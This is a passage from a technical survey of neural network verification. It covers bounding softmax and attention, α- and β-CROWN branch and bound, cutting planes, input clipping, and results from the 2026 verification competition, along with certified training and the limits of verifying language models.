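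With more than two scores, the exact range of a single weight is still easy to find, but the layer outputs a weighted average. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show in *Vertex-Softmax* how to bound this average when each score has its own range. Let vⱼ be the value being averaged for token j. Raising token j's score increases the average exactly when vⱼ is above the current average. At the maximum, the scores of all tokens with vⱼ above some threshold are therefore at their upper limits, and the other scores are at their lower limits. After sorting the vⱼ, a program has to try only about as many thresholds as there are tokens, instead of every combination of upper and lower limits. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone.

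Tightening the bounds further requires information about how the scores vary together, which a box does not contain. The scores of one token all depend on the same query, so they are usually far from independent. Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that earlier linear relaxations were imprecise because they ignored these dependencies. Zonotopes keep part of this information. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, a method with zonotope rules for both softmax and products of vectors. DeepT can also limit the combined size of several symbols, so it can handle input changes of limited total length as well as boxes.

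Xie and Alanwar keep more of the dependencies by using polynomial zonotopes. For three scores, with d₁ and d₂ the differences between the other two scores and the first, the first weight is S(−L), where L = d₁ + log(1 + e^(d₂ − d₁)). Each nonlinear function in this formula has only one argument, so Xie and Alanwar can apply their Chebyshev expansions. All the weights share the same symbols, so when the program subtracts one weight from another to see which is larger, it can use the fact that one tends to fall as the other rises. DeepT had already provided a sound set-based treatment of softmax, although Xie and Alanwar write that there was none before theirs.

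*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses polynomial zonotopes for transformers. The products of queries and keys remain polynomials in the symbols, but softmax and layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its mean and spread, add independent error terms. The exact methods for ReLU networks cannot handle these two operations either because, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* points out, exponentials and divisions fall outside linear arithmetic.

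Some questions about a language model concern only one layer, so answering them doesn't require bounding attention. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to bound how far a layer's output can differ from that of a more interpretable replacement trained to imitate it. The replacement's single hidden layer is far wider than the vectors the language model passes between layers. If the input set is a box, the program can avoid building a zonotope of that size, which would take a lot of computation. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every hidden neuron, and these ranges determine the slopes of the linear approximations. The program can then multiply the two weight matrices and the slopes between them into one small matrix. It encloses the original layer in the same form and subtracts one matrix from the other before applying the result to the input set,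 so that whatever the two layers have in common cancels.

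## Tightening neural network bounds by optimisation and splitting

Take the two-neuron network again: y = a₁ − 2a₂ with a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x in [−1, 1]. The standard lower lines gave [−1, 1] instead of the true range, [0, 0.5]. With the lower lines a₁ ≥ α₁x and a₂ ≥ α₂(x − 0.5), for any slopes between 0 and 1, the bounds become

- y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 2α₂(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α₂ + (0.5 − 2α₂)x
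- y ≥ α₁x − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.5 + (α₁ − 0.5)x.

The maximum of the upper bound over [−1, 1] is 0.5 + α₂ + |0.5 − 2α₂|, which is lowest at α₂ = 0.25. The minimum of the lower bound is −0.5 − |α₁ − 0.5|, which is highest at α₁ = 0.5. These slopes give [−0.5, 0.75], the tightest interval possible for methods that relax each neuron separately.

Splitting the problem by the sign of the first neuron's input removes the remaining error. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then a₁ = x exactly, and the second neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its upper line is 0.5x. This line gives y ≥ x − 2·0.5x = 0, and the lower line with α₂ = 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The two cases together give the exact range, [0, 0.5].

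### Tuning the slopes

A real network can have thousands of such slopes, too many to tune by hand. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune them by gradient ascent, and their method is now known as α-CROWN. The program treats the computed bound as a function of the slopes and uses ordinary machine learning software to find the direction in which the bound improves fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearer end, and repeats. Every slope in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time without finding the best values.

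α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear programming solver, even though the solver finds the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation. The solver needs fixed ranges l and u for every neuron's input, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the ranges in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so tuning the slopes also shrinks the triangles. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN's bound starts out much looser than the linear program's but soon becomes tighter. A new linear program that uses the tuned ranges gives a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

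### The branch-and-bound loop

Where tuning is not enough, verifiers split the problem into cases, as with x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 above. *Branch and bound* organises this as a loop over a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the network's output on it.
2. If the bound proves the condition, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input from the subproblem. If the output violates the condition, stop and report a counterexample.
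4. If it doesn't, choose a split, add the two resulting subproblems to the list and go back to step 1.

When the list is empty, the condition holds for every input. To prove y ≤ 0.6 in the example, the program would first compute an upper bound of 0.75, then split on the first neuron and discard both halves, because the bound on each is at most 0.5. If the program stops early, the worst bound among the discarded and remaining subproblems is still a sound bound for the whole problem.

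The list can grow exponentially, reaching 2ᵏ cases if every case needs k splits. In practice, most cases close long before every neuron has been split. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 subproblems for a digit classifier with 512 ReLU neurons and 2,535 for one with 1,024.

Speed matters as much as tightness here, because a graphics processor can run α-CROWN on hundreds of subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues compared it with BaBSR, a verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem. Both methods used BaBSR's rule for choosing splits. The test networks classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and each property had a time limit of an hour. On the deepest network, α-CROWN cut the average time from 2,855 to 82 seconds and the share of timeouts from 54% to 1.6%, although it examined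 1,439 subproblems on average and BaBSR only 365. When Xu and colleagues tested slope tuning and parallel splitting separately, they found that slope tuning was crucial.

### Split constraints as multipliers

α-CROWN uses only part of the information in a split. After a split to z ≥ 0, it replaces the neuron's triangle with the exact line a = z, but it does not use the fact that z ≥ 0 when it bounds the output. Suppose the program has split on both neurons of the example and arrives at the case where the first is inactive and the second is active. The formula is then y = −2(x − 0.5) = 1 − 2x, which reaches 3 at x = −1. The program cannot prove y ≤ 0.8, and it has no neuron left to split. In fact this is the impossible combination that NeuralSAT rules out, so the case contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that the loop is incomplete for this reason, and they call a linear programming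 solver when too many cases stay open.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead put the split constraints into the bound with *Lagrange multipliers*, which are adjustable weights on constraints. In this case −x and x − 0.5 must both be nonnegative, so adding nonnegative multiples of them to an upper bound leaves it valid:

y ≤ 1 − 2x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5), for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2, the right side is 0 for every x, which proves y ≤ 0.8. With β₁ = t and β₂ = t + 2, the right side is −t/2, which decreases without limit as t grows. The bound is therefore minus infinity, so the case is empty.

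In a deeper network, the backward calculation adds each multiplier term when it reaches the layer of the split neuron. The program tunes the β's together with the slopes, and again any permitted values give a sound bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best values give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints. Once every unstable neuron has been split, that bound is exact, so β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without a separate solver.

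On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, with the same splitting rule, β-CROWN needed an average of 205 subproblems and 6 seconds, compared with 2,455 subproblems and 106 seconds for α-CROWN. On the smallest of the three networks, β-CROWN examined more subproblems than α-CROWN (510,000 compared with 120,000), but its average time was shorter (226 seconds compared with 695) and it timed out less often (6% compared with 17%). Wang and colleagues took α-CROWN's results from its developers instead of rerunning it, so some of the difference in time may come from hardware.

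### Cutting planes

Splitting is one way past the limit of 0.75 in the example. Another is to add a *cutting plane*, a linear inequality that every true combination of values satisfies but some combinations in the relaxation violate. The relaxation reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5 with a₁ = 0.75 and a₂ = 0. The inequality

3a₁ ≤ x + 1 + 2a₂

holds for the true neuron outputs at every x in [−1, 1], but at this point it would require 2.25 ≤ 1.5. As with a split constraint, the program can add a multiple of x + 1 + 2a₂ − 3a₁ to the upper bound. With a multiplier of ⅓, a₁ cancels and y ≤ ⅓(x + 1) − (4/3)a₂. Inserting the lower line a₂ ≥ 0.25(x − 0.5) leaves y ≤ 0.5, the exact maximum, without any split.

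Useful cuts are hard to find among the many possible ones. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, accepts any linear cuts over the neurons and can take them from a mixed-integer programming solver. BICCOS derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed. For example, suppose the program has proved the condition for all inputs that make neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. No counterexample can then produce this combination. If δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the cut δ₁ ≤ δ₂ excludes the combination from all remaining subproblems.

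*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares the three methods on small image classifiers. For a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, β-CROWN verified 71% of the images, GCP-CROWN with solver cuts verified 71.5% and BICCOS verified 76%, where at most 76.5% were verifiable. For a CIFAR-10 network, they verified 42%, 47.5% and 48%, where at most 53% were verifiable. The average time per verified image rose from 4 seconds to about 10, partly because the stronger methods' averages include harder images.

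### Shrinking the input set

In the example, splitting gave the exact range only because the program recomputed the input range of the second neuron. With the old range of [−1.5, 0.5], the case x ≥ 0 would give y ≥ x − 0.5(x + 1), which is −0.5 at x = 0. Most verifiers nevertheless keep the ranges from the start of the search. For a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing the ranges takes about 10 seconds per subproblem, which is far too long for a search with thousands of subproblems.

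Clip-and-Verify stores each neuron's linear bounds as functions of the network's input and re-evaluates them on a smaller input set, which takes 0.3 seconds. The smaller set comes from inequalities the verifier has already computed. If a split requires z ≥ 0 and the stored upper bound is z ≤ c·x + d, then only inputs with c·x + d ≥ 0 can belong to the subproblem. The output bound also excludes inputs for which it already proves the property. In the example, the untuned bound y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) fails to prove y ≤ 0.8 on the whole interval but does prove it for x ≤ 0.6. On the remaining interval [0.6, 1], both neurons are active, so y = 1 − x ≤ 0.4, which completes the proof without splitting on a neuron.

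With several inputs, the remaining region usually has slanted sides. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and the verifier has derived x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1. *Relaxed clipping* replaces the region with the smallest box around it, [0, 1] × [0, 0.5], on which x₁ + x₂ can reach 1.5. *Complete clipping* keeps the inequality and finds the true maximum, 1. A single inequality needs one multiplier, and the bound is a piecewise linear function of that multiplier with one peak. The program sorts the points where the pieces meet and picks the best. With several inequalities, it optimises one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round and was almost as accurate as a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, which took 2.47 seconds.

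Three benchmarks on which the verifier splits the input box show how much computation clipping saves. Each entry gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the verified instances.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
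| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping come from the 2024 verification competition, so the subproblem counts are the fairer comparison. Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but each subproblem takes longer, and on nn4sys the total time is more than double that of relaxed clipping. Clipping increased the number of verified instances by one on ACAS Xu and did not change it on the other two benchmarks.

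Even the 96% reduction on lsnc is small compared with exponential growth, because it equals fewer than five levels of a balanced search tree, in which each level doubles the number of cases. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that neural networks keep a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping after 22 hours and 1.1 billion. For a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

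Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, with and without complete clipping on the same hardware. The table shows how many instances each configuration verified, and the last row shows how many might be verifiable.

| Method | oval22 | cifar10-resnet | cifar100 | tinyimagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
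| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

Cuts help most on oval22, whose networks are small, and clipping helps more on the two larger benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet. Cuts and clipping can be combined, but up to 37 cifar100 instances remain unresolved.

CORA, which encloses a network's outputs in a zonotope, shrinks the input set in a similar way. The input and output zonotopes share symbols, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the input. Koller and colleagues give an example in which the inputs form a square with symbols β₁ and β₂, one output is 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂, and values of 1.5 or more are unsafe. An unsafe output requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which rules out seven eighths of the square. If the output also contains symbols for relaxation errors, the condition uses their most dangerous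 values, which makes it weaker but keeps it sound. CORA then encloses the outputs of the smaller input set, which can rule out more inputs, and repeats this up to eight times per split. The resulting output sets are guaranteed to contain every unsafe output, but not every possible output. If no inputs are left, the network is safe on the original set.

This reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu and from 4,402 to 1,529 on safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. A single iteration could take more than twice as long on ACAS Xu, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On safenlp, the number of solved instances rose from 873 to 963. In the worst case, CORA still has to split the problem into exponentially many parts.

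The shared symbols also help CORA find counterexamples. CORA picks the corner of the output zonotope that reaches furthest into the unsafe region, reads off the corresponding input and runs the network on it. Within 50 iterations, this method found counterexamples for 647 safenlp instances, compared with 257 for a standard attack that follows the network's gradient.

### Relaxing several neurons together

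The cut 3a₁ ≤ x + 1 + 2a₂ is one side of the smallest convex set containing all the values that x, a₁ and a₂ can take together. *Multi-neuron relaxations* compute such inequalities systematically for groups of neurons, usually before any splitting. PRIMA, one of the strongest verifiers of this type, was for a time the main alternative to branch and bound. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a small convolutional network for MNIST, where at most 73.2% of the images could be verified. Plain linear bounds verified 15.8%, PRIMA 59.8% and β-CROWN with early stopping 72.7%. PRIMA took an average of 42 seconds per image and β-CROWN took 7. On a CIFAR-10 network with a different architecture, PRIMA and β-CROWN both reached the upper limit of 24.8%, but plain linear bounds already verified 24.1%.

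The work in joint relaxation also grows exponentially, with the number of neurons in each group. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider inequalities in which each of d neurons has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 choices of coefficients, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find the constant term of each inequality, the program computes a bound for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest.

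Shmuel and Katz therefore relax only two or three neurons jointly. They select them with a score adapted from branching heuristics, because the neurons worth splitting are usually those whose separate relaxations are too loose. They added this to Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, as a single step before the search. With a time limit of almost four hours, it solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, compared with 202 for the version with separate relaxations. A version that relaxed nearly all neurons in groups solved only 94, because it spent too long on the relaxations. Shmuel and Katz built this version themselves, so its result is weak evidence about optimised tools such as PRIMA. On a network with products and a softmax function, the same version did best, solving all 36 queries, compared with 29 when only two or three neurons were relaxed jointly and 10 with separate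 relaxations. Separate relaxations were fastest on many easy queries, where the search did not need tighter bounds.

### What to split

A program can split the problem into cases by dividing an input's range or by fixing the sign of a neuron's input. Halving an input's range tends to tighten the relaxations throughout the network, and it works for any activation function. But the number of boxes this creates in the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is five for ACAS Xu and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The process may also never end if the true maximum equals the permitted limit, because the boxes around the point where the maximum occurs can stay undecided however small they become.

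Splitting ReLU neurons ends after finitely many steps, and the number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, not inputs. It is therefore the usual choice for images. A program can also split a smooth activation at any point, but each piece is still curved and needs a relaxation. According to the developers' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

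The choice of which neuron to split can change the size of the search tree by a large factor, but testing every candidate would mean bounding two subproblems for each one. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that the BaBSR rule avoids this by using terms the program has already computed. The formula for the output bound is a sum with separate terms for each neuron. BaBSR uses these terms to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. *Filtered smart branching* (FSB) takes the best few candidates from this ranking, bounds their subproblems and chooses the neuron that gives the largest improvement.

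Wang and colleagues tried both rules with β-CROWN. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, FSB reduced the average number of subproblems from 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the deepest, it reduced the number of subproblems from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds, because its extra tests take time. One can also train a neural network to choose the splits. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this reduced the number of subproblems for a verifier based on linear programs from 1,843 to 931 on the hardest properties of the smallest network.

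For global robustness, which compares two runs of the same network, Fukuda and colleagues split on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs. Across 817 problems, this was faster and solved more instances than splitting individual neurons. However, the method is incomplete because, if the inputs differ by some d ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs can still differ by anything from 0 to d, so a relaxation error remains after every split.

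Ren and colleagues save time by skipping subproblems. The bound nearly always improves with each split along a branch of the search tree, so the program can use the improvement so far to estimate how many more splits a proof will need. It makes that many splits at once and tests the resulting subproblem. Then it searches backwards or forwards for the first point on the branch where the proof succeeds, and adds the side branches it passed to the list of subproblems still to be checked. Compared with α,β-CROWN, this reduced the average time by 17% to 29% on five networks and raised the number of certified properties from 364 to 373 out of 500. When the estimate is too high, the program has to backtrack, and in the worst case it took 16.7% longer.

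The order in which the program visits subproblems matters mainly when the condition is false, because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to resolve every subproblem. Oliva, a verifier that first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, found 44 counterexamples in the same test, while α,β-CROWN found only 7. But Oliva certified 284 properties, 80 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

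### Learning and reusing conflicts

NeuralSAT, described earlier, records combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot lead to a violation. Within a single search, recording every decision on a closed branch doesn't help, because every other branch differs in at least one of them. The program has to find a smaller set of those decisions that is enough to rule out a violation. Across several searches on the same network, however, even a full record can help.

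Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a conflict from one query remains valid in a later one if the later query's input set and unsafe set each lie within the earlier query's. For example, a program might use binary search to find the largest change ε that cannot alter an image's class. A conflict found for ε = 0.1 also holds for ε = 0.05, because every image allowed for 0.05 is also allowed for 0.1. A conflict found for 0.05 may not hold for 0.1, so each query uses only conflicts from larger values of ε. A SAT solver, which decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares each new subproblem with the stored conflicts to rule it out or deduce that further neurons must be active or inactive.

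Elsaleh and colleagues built this into Marabou and tested it on 1,000 digit images. The average time for this search fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and it finished for 185 images instead of 160. The relative gain was larger for 491 queries about the stability of a spacecraft controller, where the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In these tests, the program halves the input box whenever a query times out. Each half lies within the original box, so all the conflicts found for the original box still apply.

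The method helps little when the queries produce few conflicts. In a third test, the program looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic sign's class. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable conflicts. For those images, the average set shrank from 849 pixels to 844, although the program reached small sets sooner.

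## What neural network verifiers can prove in practice

Since 2020, developers of neural network verifiers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues organised the 2026 edition and tested 13 tools from 11 teams, up from the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. They ran the tools on Amazon machines that cost the same to rent. Each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with fewer virtual processors and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used the newer of the two graphics machines.

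An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and at least half of the participants had voted to include each benchmark. The researchers who proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The average limit over the whole track was 141 seconds. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained nothing for no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Finishing well within the time limit earned no extra points. The organisers expressed each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points and added up these percentages, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

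The table shows the first six tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
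| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance in 13 of the benchmarks. One of these was ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system. The first checks of its properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Its developers had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks themselves, which may have helped them, but the runner-up did almost as well on the same instances.

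Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built that runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, tuned slopes like those of α-CROWN, and a branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". It solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, an older verifier from the same research group. Most of these techniques were already in the literature, earlier competitions had supplied public test problems, and Bak had worked on verifiers for years. The result suggests that experts with an AI assistant can now rebuild most of the field's methods within months, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant can invent better ones. Vibecheck fell behind α,β-CROWN mainly on a few difficult benchmarks. On traffic sign classifiers, for example, it solved 22 of 45 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 36.

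### What the baseline reveals about the benchmarks

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how many instances need advanced methods. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. If neither proves the property, it stops without splitting the problem into cases.

SuperSimple still solved 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So most of the violations in these benchmarks are easy to find, and the advanced methods matter mainly for proofs. More than half of the instances SuperSimple solved came from one benchmark, safenlp, which contains almost a third of all instances. Without safenlp, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

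On malbeware, a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so this benchmark can no longer distinguish good tools from simple ones. SuperSimple proved no properties on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers, but the benchmark designers had removed all images that plain CROWN could verify, to make the task harder. The share of solved instances on these two benchmarks therefore does not measure how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen image.

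α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and 190 of them belong to five benchmarks of image classifiers. The traffic sign networks, most of whose weights are restricted to −1 and 1, were harder still to verify. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any property.

### Many parameters or many uncertain inputs

The networks in the main track have between about 100 and 138 million parameters, and between 1 and 150,528 inputs. The size of a network is a poor guide to its difficulty:

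| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| vggnet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| tllverifybench (artificial networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cgan (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| lsnc_relu (quadrotor control) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| cifar100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
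| vit (small photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute bounds once. The looseness of the bounds depends more on the unstable neurons, the only ReLU neurons that need a relaxation. Suppose a neuron adds up 3,072 pixel values with weights of 0.02 or −0.02, and the sum is 0.1 for the original image. If only one pixel can change, by at most 1/255, the sum changes by less than 0.0001 and the neuron stays active. If every pixel can change by that much, the sum can change by 0.24 and the neuron becomes unstable. This helps explain the success on vggnet16, where some of the properties allow only one pixel to change.

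Having few inputs also makes it practical to split their ranges. With two inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces gives only 10,000 small boxes, and most neurons are stable on most of them.

For their relusplitter benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote networks to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, some of which use the original networks, while SuperSimple solved 52.

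Small networks can also be hard to verify. On lsnc_relu, where the network has 275 parameters, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. The input sets are regions of flight states, so the bounds must hold over a much wider range than the neighbourhood of one image.

The theoretical hardness of verification is not what limits current tools. The sat_relu benchmark encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 instances.

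### How far this is from language models

VGG-16, the network in vggnet16, is slightly larger than the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Current large language models have hundreds of billions, over a thousand times as many. But as the table shows, size is only part of the difficulty. Language models also contain attention layers, and the set of possible texts has no simple description.

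The competition's vit benchmark gives an idea of how hard attention is to verify. It consists of two image transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads each. The designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of the 200 images when each pixel could change by up to 1/255. The designers had removed the easiest images, as in the other image benchmarks. ACT, a verifier that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, but the competition had little means of testing these answers because the designers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample.

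Verified results on GPT-2 concern individual attention layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests bounds for the first attention layer on 480 queries from five text samples. A full polynomial zonotope would need about 590,000 generators for every attention score, so the method computes the bounds directly from the formula for the score, which takes about a second per sample. CROWN gave better results than interval arithmetic on small models but worse results on GPT-2. The paper also extends its method to the second layer, but this is still far from a bound on the text the model produces.

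Even a verifier that handled attention perfectly would need a specified input set. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A sound verifier that can only run the model and observe its output may have to try them all. The paper therefore concludes that practical verification needs input sets with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern.

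The safenlp benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. Its designers generated variants of a sentence that kept its meaning, such as paraphrases and versions with changed characters, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They computed the smallest box containing all of these lists. The verifier has to show that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons assigns every point in the box to the same class. The benchmark includes two such classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

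α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, and 662 of them had counterexamples. But a counterexample here is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may lie outside the box. A proof about the classifier therefore does not guarantee that it handles every rewording correctly.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to give correct answers, regardless of how loose the verifier's bounds will be. *Certified training* includes those bounds in the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. A typical loss for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Suppose an image has m = 2, an attack finds a nearby image with m = 1, and interval arithmetic proves only that m is at least −1 for all nearby images. The loss is 0.13 at the original image and 0.31 at the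 one the attack found. At m = −1 it would be 1.31, so the worst-case loss over nearby images is between 0.31 and 1.31.

*Adversarial training* minimises the loss at the attacked image. This makes networks harder to fool, but they usually remain hard to verify. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) instead minimises a computed upper bound on the loss. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that interval bounds currently give the best results in certified training, although they are among the loosest.

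Minimising only the interval bound can cost a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix the two approaches. *MTL-IBP* minimises a weighted average,

w·(loss at the interval bound) + (1 − w)·(loss at the attacked image).

With w = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.41. *SABR* runs the interval calculation on a smaller box around an attacked image. Its loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this does not affect the soundness of the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

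One benchmark in the 2026 competition comes from six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. The *standard accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. The *certified accuracy* is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no permitted change alters the class. A limit of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 2. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

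| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

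Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks with guarantees at 8/255 have a standard accuracy almost 40 percentage points lower, and the guarantees cover only about a third of the images.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. The verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample for these images, so the certified accuracies are lower bounds. At 2/255, the true share of robust images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so we can't tell which is more robust. The competition used 60 instances from these networks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and SuperSimple found all 11 known counterexamples but no proofs.

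Published accuracies in this field also tend to be somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which should be used only for the final evaluation. When the team chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse on the test images. After tuning all methods equally thoroughly, the team also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Plain IBP, from 2018, is still among the best methods there for relatively high standard accuracy.

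The checks are slow. Verifying the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for MTL-IBP at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings were best, so they recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify.

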